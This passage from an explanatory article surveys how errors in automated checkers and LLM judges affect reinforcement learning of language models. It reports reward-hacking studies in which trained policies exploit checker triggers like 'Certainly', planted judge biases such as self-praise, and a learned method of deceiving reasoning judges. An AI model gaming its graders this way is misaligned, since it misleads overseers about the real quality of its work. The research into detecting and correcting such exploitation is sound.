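| AutoRubric | The agent's messages and tool log | 11.1% | 7.6% |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | Files, which it reads with its own tools in a planned workflow | 18.5% | 19.8% |

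Opening the original files helped only a little on the banking tasks. AutoRubric never opened them and came within two points of Gandalf overall. The gap was wider for criteria about accounting logic, where AutoRubric was wrong 16.2% of the time and Gandalf 10.9%. But AutoRubric was slightly better than Gandalf at tracing values from one part of a deliverable to another. Agent-as-a-Judge did worst, even though it had access to the files.

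The personal-assistant tasks show more clearly what happens when a checker lacks evidence. Text from changed files often doesn't show whether the agent sent a message or booked an appointment. Archipelago's error rate doubled on these tasks, while AutoRubric, which could read the tool calls, did well. The four systems also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of missing evidence.

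A judge with access to the agent's environment could alter the work it is grading. Gandalf's judge therefore starts only after the agent has finished. It works on a temporary copy under a separate user account, and its tools cannot change the agent's files or the environment's data.

Such inspection is expensive for reward training. Gandalf, running on Gemini 3 Flash, cost $9.81 to grade the 24 banking episodes, or about $0.41 each. At that price, grading as many attempts as DeepSeek-R1-Zero made in training would cost about $2.2 million. Each task has about 103 criteria, so an error rate of 9.2% also means about nine wrong verdicts per episode. Dücker and colleagues did not train an agent on these verdicts, so it is unknown whether a more accurate checker of this kind would produce a better agent.

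## How wrong labels change the trained model

Gandalf gave a wrong verdict on 9.2% of the banking criteria. If a developer used a checker with that error rate as a reward, the errors might slow the policy's training slightly or ruin the policy, depending mostly on whether the policy can learn to trigger them.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) separates random errors from systematic ones. The chance of a random error depends only on whether the response is correct. If a fault reverses one verdict in ten at random, for example, rewording a response does not change its chance of being misjudged. Systematic errors depend on the problem or on the content of the response, so their rate can change as training changes what the model writes.

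The policy can exploit only some systematic errors. A wrong reference answer affects only its own problem. A checker that accepts any response containing the word "Certainly" is more dangerous, because the policy can write that word in every response. Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive exploitable if the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it.

### How random errors shrink the signal

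Let $r$ be the reward a response deserves, 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and let $\tilde r$ be the reward the checker gives. With a false-positive rate $f$ and a false-negative rate $n$, the checker accepts a correct response with probability $1-n$ and a wrong one with probability $f$. One formula covers both cases:

$$E[\tilde r \mid r] = f + (1 - f - n)\,r = f + J r$$

Youden's index, $J = 1 - f - n$, is the checker's acceptance rate for correct responses minus its acceptance rate for wrong ones. If the checker accepts 20% of wrong responses ($f = 0.2$) and rejects 10% of correct ones ($n = 0.1$), the average reward is 0.9 for a correct response and 0.2 for a wrong one, so $J$ is 0.7.

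In the earlier group of eight rollouts with three correct, the average reward is now (3 × 0.9 + 5 × 0.2)/8 = 0.4625. A correct rollout scores 0.4375 above this average, compared with 0.625 under a perfect checker, and a wrong rollout scores 0.2625 below it, compared with 0.375. Both differences are 0.7 times their original size. The constant $f$ has no effect because GRPO subtracts the group's mean, which removes anything added to every rollout's reward.

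GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which makes random errors more harmful on hard problems. Suppose the policy solves a problem 5% of the time. In a large group, a perfect checker gives rewards with a standard deviation of 0.22, so the advantages of correct and wrong rollouts differ by 1/0.22, or about 4.6. With the errors above, the standard deviation rises to 0.42 and the average difference falls to 0.7/0.42, or about 1.7, which is 36% of the difference with a perfect checker.

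### Learning, drift and unlearning

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, use this difference to predict a whole training run. Let $b$ be the probability that the policy answers a problem wrongly, $\eta$ the learning rate and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the rewards. In the simplest version of their model, with one kind of correct answer and one kind of wrong answer,

$$\frac{db}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,b^2(1-b)^2$$

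Every factor except $J$ is positive, so the sign of $J$ determines the direction of training. If $J$ is above zero, wrong answers become rarer until they vanish. If $J$ is zero, the checker accepts correct and wrong answers equally often, and the policy only drifts. If $J$ is below zero, the checker accepts wrong answers more often than correct ones, and training eliminates the correct ones. Rad and colleagues summarise the positive case as "rate, not fate", meaning that errors delay learning but do not change its final result.

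This conclusion depends on several assumptions:

- The errors are random, so both rates apply equally to every response.
- The policy takes small steps and learns from the average over very many rollouts.
- The policy already solves the problem some of the time, since training cannot reinforce an answer that never appears.
- There is no penalty for drifting away from a reference model.

The last assumption matters in practice because many training recipes include such a penalty. The policy then settles where the reward and the penalty balance. That point depends on $J$, so more training cannot close the gap.

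Even without the penalty, the delay depends on more than $J$. Rad and colleagues estimate that training at $J = 0.5$ takes roughly twice as many steps. But their analysis shows that late in training, the share of wrong answers falls as $1/t^2$ when there are no false negatives and only as $1/t$ when there are some. With false negatives, training must therefore run 100 times as long to cut that share to a hundredth, instead of ten times as long.

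They tested the predictions by training Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems and flipping the test results at random. The untrained model solved 12.8% of the validation problems. After two passes through the training data, the averages over five runs were:

| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
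| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The direction of learning changes where the theory predicts. All the runs stopped after 1,410 steps, when the noisy ones still trailed the clean ones, so they do not show that the two reach the same accuracy in the end.

The two rows with $J = 0.3$ also suggest that false positives harm training more than false negatives do. This may be because, at an accuracy of 12.8%, the formula gives a $J/\sigma$ of about 1.6 when all the errors are false negatives and 0.7 when all are false positives. The policy should therefore at first learn more than twice as fast when all the errors are false negatives.

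Models can also react differently to the same noise. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments by Lv and colleagues in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 when the rewards for 40% of questions were reversed, compared with 75.9% without errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed, where $J$ is 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. These differences make it hard to generalise from the available experiments, because 44 of the 46 studies in the survey that train a policy use a Qwen model. Most of the tasks are mathematical, and the policies rarely exceed 32 billion parameters.

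### "Good enough" and "destructive"

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP's short Python tasks, with the share of tests passed as the reward. In their main experiment, each group of rollouts had a fixed probability of having all its test results reversed.

Reversing up to 20% of groups lowered the average validation reward by less than 1 point from its clean value of 89.0%. Reversing 30% lowered it by 2.0 points, and reversing 40% or more lowered it substantially. Each estimate comes from three to six runs. With 20% of groups reversed, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so the experiment does not rule out a moderate loss.

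Reversing all the labels in a group is a mild form of error because it changes the sign of every advantage but not its size. If this happens to 20% of groups, the average advantage is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 times the clean one, so it still has the correct sign. If all the rollouts in a group are equally bad, they remain equal after the reversal and contribute nothing to training.

Errors on individual rollouts don't have this property. With rewards of 0 or 1, flipping each verdict with 10% probability produces at least one false positive in 57% of groups where all eight rollouts are wrong. Plesner and colleagues found larger losses from such errors than from reversing whole groups. Clean training reached a best validation reward of 90.0%. At a 10% error rate, the best reward was 89.1% when they reversed whole groups, 86.4% for single rollouts and 85.4% for single test results. The last two figures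 come from only two runs each.

Gupta and Joshi cite this work as advising developers to put precision first. Plesner and colleagues now say that their experiment with unequal error rates cannot separate the effects of precision and recall.

Zhu and Kang reached the more pessimistic conclusion in *Noisy Data Is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. According to Gupta and Joshi, Zhu and Kang replaced correct reference answers with wrong answers taken from the model's own mistakes, though Egashira and colleagues describe the wrong answers as coming from another language model. Average scores on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the labels were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were.

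At low error rates, the two sets of results are closer than the titles suggest. A loss of 1.5 points lies within the intervals that Plesner and colleagues report at 5% and 20% noise. The more important difference is that a wrong reference gives the same wrong signal every time a problem comes up, while Plesner and colleagues draw new errors each time, so the correct signal tends to outweigh them over several passes.

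In the earlier example, where 78 is stored as the answer to the prime problem, the false-negative rate is 100% and the false-positive rate is 40% (two of the five wrong rollouts). $J$ on this problem is therefore −0.4, even if the average over the whole dataset is close to 1. If the stored answer were a random number, hardly any rollout would match it and the group would usually contribute nothing. A wrong answer that came from a model is worse here because the policy is likely to make the same mistake.

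That explanation is incomplete because it treats each problem separately. Egashira and colleagues report that such labels only reduced the gains, while random answers made performance collapse. If the explanation were complete, training only on such labels should make the policy worse than it was at the start. A rollout that matches a plausible wrong answer may still contain mostly sound reasoning, and rewarding it could help on other problems. Some models also improve with random rewards, as discussed in a later section.

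### Planting errors in an arithmetic checker

Egashira and colleagues used the task of adding and subtracting decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, because the answers are unambiguous and they wanted to know exactly when the checker was wrong. They started from a perfect checker and added one kind of error at a time. They trained the base models Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps with DAPO, sampling four rollouts per problem. No problem appeared twice, so the models could not memorise answers.

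The table shows how often each trained model was right on 500 new problems. Before training, Qwen scored 20.6% and OLMo scored 16.2%.

| Error in the checker | Qwen | OLMo | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% | Normal learning |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% | Delay |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% | Delay |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common LaTeX bracket | 85.2% | 93.0% | Delay |
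| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct value | 69.2% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | Collapse |

In a delayed run, accuracy lags behind clean training but ends up close to it. OLMo with random rejections fits this description only loosely, since it was still 13.5 points behind at the end. Systematic rejections did little harm when the models could avoid them. In an extreme test, the checker rejected every correct answer written in English, so at first it rejected nearly all correct answers. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo inserted repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic.

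Training plateaus when the policy learns a second way to earn the reward, one that does not interfere with solving the problem. When the checker accepted approximate answers, its false-positive rate rose to nearly 100% by about step 50. Almost every rollout then earned a 1, so the advantages were zero and learning stalled.

In a collapse, the second way to earn the reward makes the policy worse at the task. The models trained with "python" as the trigger wrote Python-like code followed by an invented output. For the problem above, one response gave −33.054 instead of 79.637. The models that learned to write "Certainly" just put it before otherwise normal working.

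Some systematic false positives don't have these effects. When the checker accepted any response within a certain length range, the false-positive rate mostly stayed below 30% and training was only delayed, probably because the models couldn't easily control the length of their responses. Similarly, Zhang's leaky MBPP tests raised the reward but hardly changed accuracy on new tasks.

### Why a low error rate can end in collapse

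To explain why "Certainly" and "python" had different effects, Egashira and colleagues measure whether responses containing a trigger tend to be better or worse than others. They call this the conditional advantage of a trigger $t$:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y_i \in S_t} A^*(y_i)$$

Here $S_t$ is the set of responses that contain the trigger, and $A^*(y_i)$ is the advantage that response $y_i$ would receive from a perfect checker. In the earlier group with three correct rollouts, a phrase that appears in two correct rollouts and one wrong one has a conditional advantage of (1.29 + 1.29 − 0.77)/3 = +0.60. A phrase that appears in one correct rollout and three wrong ones has a conditional advantage of −0.26.

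The researchers then chose three-word phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of the untrained OLMo model's responses. They trained a separate model for each of about 60 phrases, with a checker that accepted every response containing the phrase. Four of the runs illustrate the pattern:

| Trigger phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
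| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage spread along with correct answers, even if they were rare at first, and accuracy reached a plateau. For phrases with a negative conditional advantage, the outcome depended on how often the policy wrote them at first. It seldom wrote "let me verify", so it learned arithmetic before it came across the free reward, and the phrase disappeared. But it wrote "reason step by" often enough to be rewarded for it early, and it ended up repeating the prompt without answering.

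Before training, the checker that accepted "reason step by" would have scored fairly well, with a $J$ of at least about 0.85, because at most about 15% of the untrained model's wrong responses could have contained the phrase and the checker made no other errors. A checker that accepted half of all wrong answers at random had a $J$ of only 0.5, yet OLMo still reached 87.4% with it. The two checkers affect training differently because the policy can raise the first one's error rate by writing the phrase more often, but cannot influence the random one's.

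Egashira and colleagues reached the same conclusion in another experiment, without trigger words. They halved the range of the checker that accepted approximate answers, so that it covered only values above the correct answer or only values below it. This lowered the initial false-positive rate but made the final results worse, especially for OLMo. The narrower range apparently taught the models to guess consistently too high or too low.

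The effect of a faulty checker can also depend on the policy's existing habits. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a model already trained to follow instructions, never wrote "python" during training and learned normally with the same faulty checker. The main results held over three random seeds and in a shorter run with a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. However, they come from a single arithmetic task with planted errors, and a natural checker may have several interacting flaws. A policy can still find an exploitable error nobody planted, as happened with the checker that Huang and colleagues fine-tuned, which accepted a single opening brace.

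### Correcting for known error rates

If errors are random and their rates are known, a developer can adjust the training update. Cai and colleagues propose two methods. The backward correction solves the formula for the expected reward for $r$:

$$\hat r = \frac{\tilde r - f}{1 - f - n}$$

With $f$ = 20% and $n$ = 10%, an accepted response counts as 0.8/0.7 = 1.14 and a rejected one as −0.2/0.7 = −0.29. A correct response then averages 0.9 × 1.14 − 0.1 × 0.29 = 1, and a wrong one averages 0.2 × 1.14 − 0.8 × 0.29 = 0, as they would with a perfect checker. The method requires knowing both error rates, and it becomes unstable when $J$ is small. At $J = 0.1$, accepted and rejected responses differ by 10 instead of 1, so each of the checker's errors has a large effect.

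The forward correction needs only the false-negative rate, $n$. It multiplies the update for an accepted response by $n$ and the update for a rejected one by $n - 1$, which gives weights of +0.1 and −0.9 in this example. The average weight is 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0 for a correct response and 0.2 × 0.1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = −0.7 for a wrong one. So the policy learns by making wrong responses less likely, which leaves more probability for correct ones.

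Both corrections have to replace GRPO's normalised advantage, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation would cancel them if a developer applied them to the rewards beforehand.

Cai and colleagues estimate $n$ from the roughly 10% of rejections that they send to TinyV. Suppose the rule accepts 900 responses and rejects 1,000, and TinyV overturns 10 of the 100 rejections it reviews. Scaling up to all 1,000 rejections gives an estimated 100 false negatives among about 1,000 correct responses, so $n$ is about 10%. The estimate assumes that every response the rule accepts is correct, which is reasonable for most rule-based mathematics checkers but not for a weak test suite.

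Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2 when false negatives depended on the answer's format. With real checkers, the gain over the rule's reward was only 1.2 to 2.8 points. Egashira and colleagues describe the correction as effectively a change in the learning rate. That description fits the backward method, because once the mean is subtracted, dividing by $J$ makes every advantage larger by the same factor, as a higher learning rate would.

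Zhu and Kang found that the forward correction failed on wrong labels that followed the model's own errors, even when they supplied the true error rates. A single rate doesn't identify which problems have wrong answers, and on those problems the checker rejects every correct response. Gupta and Joshi found no test of either correction against exploitable errors, and both corrections are unlikely to work there. As the policy learns the trigger, $f$ approaches 1 and $J$ falls to zero or below, where both methods fail.

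### Why training records cannot reveal accepted errors

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that monitoring rewards, responses and gradients during training is not enough in general to detect an exploit. They assume a fixed checker that accepts every correct response and some wrong ones.

Two situations can have the same checker, problems and initial policy even though every accepted response is correct in one and some are wrong in the other. Training uses only the checker's verdicts, which are the same in both situations, so the rewards, updates and responses occur with the same probabilities. An alarm based only on records of these must therefore go off equally often in both.

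For the same reason, no method based on the records alone can guarantee fewer accepted errors without risking the loss of correct responses. If the correct accepted responses were wrong and the wrong ones correct, the records would stay the same, but an update that had removed errors would now remove correct answers. A person can still recognize an exploit, such as a lone brace in the answer box, by using knowledge of the task that the checker's verdicts do not contain.

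Moya and colleagues also show that exploits can grow because the reward increases the probability of wrong accepted responses in proportion to how common they already are. In a small simulated problem, accuracy rose throughout training when 10% of the initially accepted responses were wrong. With 30% wrong, accuracy rose and then fell, and with 50% it fell from the start. The reward kept rising in all three runs, so it alone would not have distinguished them.

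The proposed remedy is to audit some of the accepted responses to find out whether they are really correct. The training update then lowers the probability of the errors found, and a further adjustment keeps this from slowing the growth in overall acceptance. Every accepted response is either correct or an error, so if errors become less common while the acceptance rate stays the same, correct responses must become more common.

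In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen2-0.5B to replace digits according to rules. The checker looked only at the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on a mixture of correct answers, copied hints and answers that the checker would reject. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of responses to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. Auditing all accepted responses during training raised the share of correct responses to 97.2%, and auditing a quarter of them raised it to 95.2%.

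Egashira and colleagues had some success with a simpler method, replacing the faulty checker with a perfect one at regular intervals. Using the perfect checker on one step in ten was enough that most plateaus became only delays. To prevent the "python" collapse, they had to use it on every second step. In most cases the policy kept writing the trigger but learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

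Both methods need a reliable source of correct verdicts, which a developer with a faulty checker usually lacks. They may also need many verdicts. If a checker accepted half of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 5.3 million rollouts, auditing a quarter of the accepted ones would take about 660,000 verdicts. Moya and colleagues also assume that the audits are correct and acknowledge that inaccurate audits can weaken the correction.

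## Judges and rubrics where no rule can decide

If a parent asks what to do about a baby's fever, there are many good replies, and no program can match them all to a stored answer. To train a model on such questions, developers use a judge, usually another language model, to grade each response against a rubric.

### From criteria to a reward

A rubric for the fever question might have three criteria. The judge reads the question, the response and the rubric, and marks each criterion as met or not met:

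| Criterion | Weight | Does the response meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the parent to seek urgent care if the baby is under three months old | 5 | Yes |
| Says what temperature counts as a fever and how to measure it | 3 | No, it gives only the temperature |
| Advises the parent to keep offering feeds | 2 | Yes |

The reward is the weighted share of the criteria that the judge marks as met:

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k\,g_k}{\sum_k w_k} = \frac{5 \times 1 + 3 \times 0 + 2 \times 1}{5 + 3 + 2} = 0.7$$

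Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is the verdict on it, 1 or 0. If the judge credits the second criterion without noticing that half of what it requires is missing, the reward rises to 1.0.

GRPO can turn this mistake into a strong signal. Suppose all eight responses in a group deserve 0.7 and the judge makes the mistake on only one. That response gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as it would get under a rule that accepted it and rejected the other seven. The criterion's weight makes no difference in this case, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

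A criterion can also have a negative weight if it describes something the response should avoid, such as recommending aspirin for a baby. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, add points when the response avoids the fault. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) subtracts points when the response commits it. The two rewards differ only by a fixed shift and scale, so they give the same advantages within a GRPO group unless the second method clips a reward at 0 or 1.

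Most developers use the weighted average. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal et al., 2025) calls this explicit aggregation and compares it with implicit aggregation, where the judge reads the whole checklist and returns a single score.

### Who writes the criteria, and what training gains

HealthBench, which Arora and colleagues released in 2025, has 5,000 conversations about health, each with its own rubric. Physicians wrote the criteria, which cover factual accuracy, safety and communication.

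Training sets are often too large for that. Mahmoud and colleagues trained on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science questions, with rubrics from RubricHub, a dataset whose criteria are generated automatically from reference responses. Gupta and Joshi report that policies trained on rubrics written with reference answers scored 35.9 on HealthBench, while those trained on rubrics written without them scored 32.0. A likely reason is that without a reference answer, a rubric's author, whether a person or a model, can leave out an important fact or get one wrong.

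*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* shows what training with the weighted average can gain. Its researchers trained a separate copy of Qwen3-4B for each field:

| Benchmark | Subject | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| WritingBench | Writing | 49.2 | 64.6 |
| Arena-Hard | Dialogue | 12.9 | 17.3 |
| HealthBench | Health advice | 26.1 | 31.9 |
| ResearchQA | Research questions | 51.8 | 62.9 |
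| GPQA-Diamond | Science, fixed answers | 41.1 | 44.7 |
| MedQA | Medical exams, fixed answers | 65.2 | 62.6 |

Judges score the first four benchmarks, so a policy could improve on them partly by learning what earns high scores from judges. The last two have fixed answers, and their scores moved in opposite directions. Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Who Teaches Which Token?*, give further evidence that the gains can be real. After they trained Qwen3-4B with rubric rewards for scientific reasoning, its score rose from 41.4% to 43.9% on GPQA-Diamond and from 80.9% to 85.1% on MATH-500.

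Breaking quality down into criteria may itself help. Gupta and Joshi describe a checklist-based judge that trained better policies than specialised reward models did, although it was less accurate on RewardBench, a fixed test of judges. One possible reason is that a policy can more easily raise a single overall score through a surface feature such as length. As with xVerify, a judge's accuracy on stored responses did not predict its value as a reward.

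### Misread criteria and missing ones

A rubric reward can fail because the judge misreads a criterion, as in the fever example, or because the rubric omits something that matters. A more accurate judge can fix only the first problem. If no criterion penalises false statements, even a perfect judge will give full marks to a response that meets every criterion but contains five errors.

Mahmoud and colleagues designed an experiment to separate the two. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in four runs, using a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B) on both medicine and science. A panel of three other models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) applied the same rubrics to the same responses but had no influence on training. Any difference between the training judge's scores and the panel's therefore comes from how they applied the criteria.

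On the untrained model's responses, the strong judge agreed with the panel's majority on 92.1% of criteria in both medicine and science. The weak judge agreed on 82.9% in medicine and 75.8% in science. In medicine, the weak judge wrongly accepted 10.3% of all criteria and wrongly rejected 6.8%. Gupta and Joshi cite these figures as evidence that rubric judges mostly err by accepting, but they are shares of all verdicts, so they depend on how many criteria were really met. If 30% were met, the judge would have accepted about 15% of the unmet criteria and rejected about 23% of the met ones.

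To see what training rewarded, Mahmoud and colleagues looked every 25 steps at the criteria that the training judge had just begun to credit. They counted a credit as wrong only if all three panel members rejected it:

| Training judge | Wrong share of new credits, medicine | Wrong share of new credits, science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

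In the weak-judge runs, the weak judge's reward kept rising while the panel's levelled off. By the end, the panel judged that most of the criteria the weak judge newly marked as met had not been met. The medical policy trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 on HealthBench, which a different model graded, at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.316. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters followed the same pattern under the weak judge, so a larger policy did not solve the problem. Each result comes from a single run.

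The wrong credits fell into three groups of similar size:

- In 36.0% of cases, the response met only part of a criterion, like the missing measurement advice in the fever example.
- In 34.6%, the judge credited something that the response had only implied.
- In 29.4%, the judge accepted a related point instead of the required one. For example, it might credit advice to seek urgent care because the response mentions doctors.

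The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. Some judges accept empty or irrelevant responses.

### Higher scores for worse answers

The strong-judge run in medicine shows the second problem. Using the rubrics, the panel members preferred the trained model to the original on 85.8% of prompts, but when the same judges compared the responses without a rubric, they preferred the original on 78.4%.

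The rubric-free judges also rated each response from 1 to 7 on several qualities. Training raised the rating for completeness by 1.07 points but lowered the ratings for factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91, and the overall rating by 1.02.

The makeup of the rubrics may explain this. Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify 12,956 criteria, and those that reward a response for including something carried 90.2% of the total weight. Only 8.6% went to criteria that require the judge to verify a claim or that forbid something. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that responses met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share met in the second group slipped from 51.6% to 49.6%. This imbalance in weight is probably common, because listing what a good answer should mention is easier than listing every way it could be wrong or bloated. HealthBench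 also gives most of its weight, 76.1%, to criteria that reward inclusion.

The rubric-free judges had instructions to count false claims and to prefer a short, accurate response to a longer one with several errors, which may have contributed to the reversal. These priorities are reasonable for medical advice, but they penalise what the trained model did more of. The 78.4% therefore reflects a different set of criteria and is not a neutral measure of quality.

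### Whether the reference judges are reliable

Mahmoud and colleagues compared all their judges with medical and science experts on about 3,200 criterion verdicts per field. They measured agreement with macro-F1, which gives met and unmet criteria equal weight even if one is more common. The panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3, and the strong training judge scored 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science. The weak judge scored 76.3 and 74.5 in the same fields.

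The panel's judgments were therefore no closer to the experts' than the strong judge's were. When the panel and the strong judge disagree, the expert check gives little reason to side with the panel, so the "wrong" credits in the strong-judge runs are better described as disputed. The evidence against the weak judge is stronger, because its judgments were further from the experts' and its runs also did worse on HealthBench. But the experts judged responses from older GPT-4 models, so nobody knows whether the panel is as accurate on responses that a policy has optimised for a judge.

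A panel also contains less evidence than its size suggests, because language models often make the same mistakes. If the errors of $n$ judges have an average correlation of $\rho$, the panel is worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the average correlation was 0.391, so nine judges were worth 9/4.13, or about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened on less than one item in the whole set.

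Adding judges soon stops helping, because $n_{\text{eff}}$ can never exceed $1/\rho$. At a correlation of 0.391, a thousand judges would be worth fewer than 2.6 independent ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were worth 3.51 independent ones, even when they all agreed. Ignoring the correlation can make a small difference look conclusive. In repeated samples of 100 comparisons, a test that counted every judge's vote separately found a significant result 79% of the time, compared with 52% for a test that counted each comparison once.

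Two papers have evidence on how to choose the judges. *SynthAVE* (2026) used judges to label product data. Their errors had a correlation of 0.53 when the judges came from the same model family and 0.34 when they came from different families, so changing the family helped more than changing the prompt. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* concludes that family, prompt and training seed do not fully explain the shared errors. If a correlation of 0.34 also applied to a panel of three models from different companies, the panel would provide about as much evidence as 1.8 independent judges.

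A panel can still be better than one model. The 21 judges in *SynthAVE* were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent judges, but together they outperformed every individual judge. Gupta and Joshi found two methods of combining votes that account for shared errors. One beat majority voting on most benchmarks, while the other closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges. Nobody had tested either method as a training reward.

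### Planting a bias in the judge

Researchers who build a known fault into a judge don't have to infer its mistakes from disagreements. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) had one judge score each response against the rubric. A second judge added 0.5 to the score if the response had a particular feature: certain words, a certain tone, a certain layout or self-praise. They trained Qwen3-4B with each of the four biases on HealthBench and on an instruction-following dataset.

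In six of the eight runs, the policy learned to exploit the bias. The reward with the bonus kept rising, while the score without it stalled or fell. The exploitation began between steps 68 and 478, depending on the run.

The timing depended on how often the feature occurred in good responses. Wang and colleagues measured this early in training with an odds ratio, which is above 1 if the feature is more common in successful responses and below 1 if it is less common in them. On the instruction dataset, the ratio for certain words was 1.09, and exploitation began at step 116. For self-praise, the ratio was 0.53, and exploitation began at step 478. A feature that accompanies good answers spreads along with them, much like the trigger phrases that Egashira and colleagues studied. A short test run could therefore miss a bias that the policy exploits only later.

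A bias discovered late could still do serious damage. Training without a planted bias raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with the self-praise bias lowered it to 36.1. With the other two exploited biases, the score rose only slightly.

The "clean" score in this experiment comes from Qwen3.5-27B without a planted bias, but the model still has biases of its own. The researchers therefore know when the policy exploited the planted bias, but not whether it also exploited others. Gupta and Joshi report that an agent with access only to the training logs flagged all six exploited runs, so regularly inspecting responses and scores might catch similar problems elsewhere.

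### Judges that reason before scoring

A judge that reasons through a response before scoring it might be harder to fool. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with GPT-OSS-120B as the gold standard. Smaller Qwen3 models were trained to reproduce its scores from 0 to 9, some with written reasoning and some without. These judges then provided the rewards for training other models, and GPT-OSS-120B scored the results.

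Trained judges with and without reasoning agreed with GPT-OSS-120B about equally well on stored responses, but they had very different effects when used as rewards. With non-reasoning judges, the training reward rose while the gold-standard score eventually fell. Giving those judges rubrics written by GPT-OSS-120B did not solve the problem. With reasoning judges, the gold-standard score rose to a high level.

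When the researchers read the responses, they found that the policy had learned a systematic way to deceive the judges instead of doing the tasks well, even though the judges' instructions already included a rule against responses designed to win high scores. The method worked on both GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-4.1, the default judge of Arena-Hard. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash and ranked above several much stronger models.

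The gold judge failed here partly because the training judges had learned from its scores and reasoning, so a response that exploited what they had learned was likely to work on the gold judge too. GPT-4.1 was not used in the training, but OpenAI made both it and GPT-OSS-120B, so its failure does not show whether another company's judge would have the same weakness.

Mahmoud and colleagues also used GPT-OSS-120B as their strong judge, and their policy showed no growing exploitation of it after about 475 steps. Liu and colleagues trained for up to 1,200 steps and asked the judge for an overall score instead of verdicts on specific criteria. Either difference could explain why the policies Liu and colleagues trained learned to exploit the judge, so the 475-step result does not show that the judge would resist exploitation in a longer run.

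### Stronger judges and known cases

A stronger judge is the most direct remedy for misread criteria. In all four of Mahmoud and colleagues' runs, the overall rating from rubric-free judges fell after training. The strong judge reduced the drop from 2.26 to 0.95 points in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. Gupta and Joshi cite another study in which judges that were at most 81% accurate made the policy worse, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it.

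Judging can take a lot of compute, since the judge has to read every rollout. Liu and colleagues used as many GPUs to run the reasoning judge as to train the policy.

Before choosing a judge, a developer can measure its error rates on cases where the right verdict is known. This can reveal an unexpected kind of error. Gupta and Joshi describe a reward model for mathematics that accepted only 2.0% of deliberately corrupted answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. A developer who knows both rates can correct the training update for them, which raised mathematics scores by up to 6.7 points in one study.

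Experts can supply the known cases for open-ended tasks, but they disagree with each other. Mahmoud and colleagues note that their panel's agreement with the experts was already within the range other studies report between human graders. More calibration against expert labels may therefore not show which of two good judges is better.

Calibration can also go out of date as the policy changes. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a judge without reference answers rejected 68% of wrong responses from a weaker model but only 17% from a stronger one. A developer should therefore repeat the calibration on responses from later in training.

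Known cases can test the rubric as well as the judge. Before any training, the researchers behind *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical questions and measured how each edit changed the reward, on a scale of 100:

| Edit to the answer | Change in reward |
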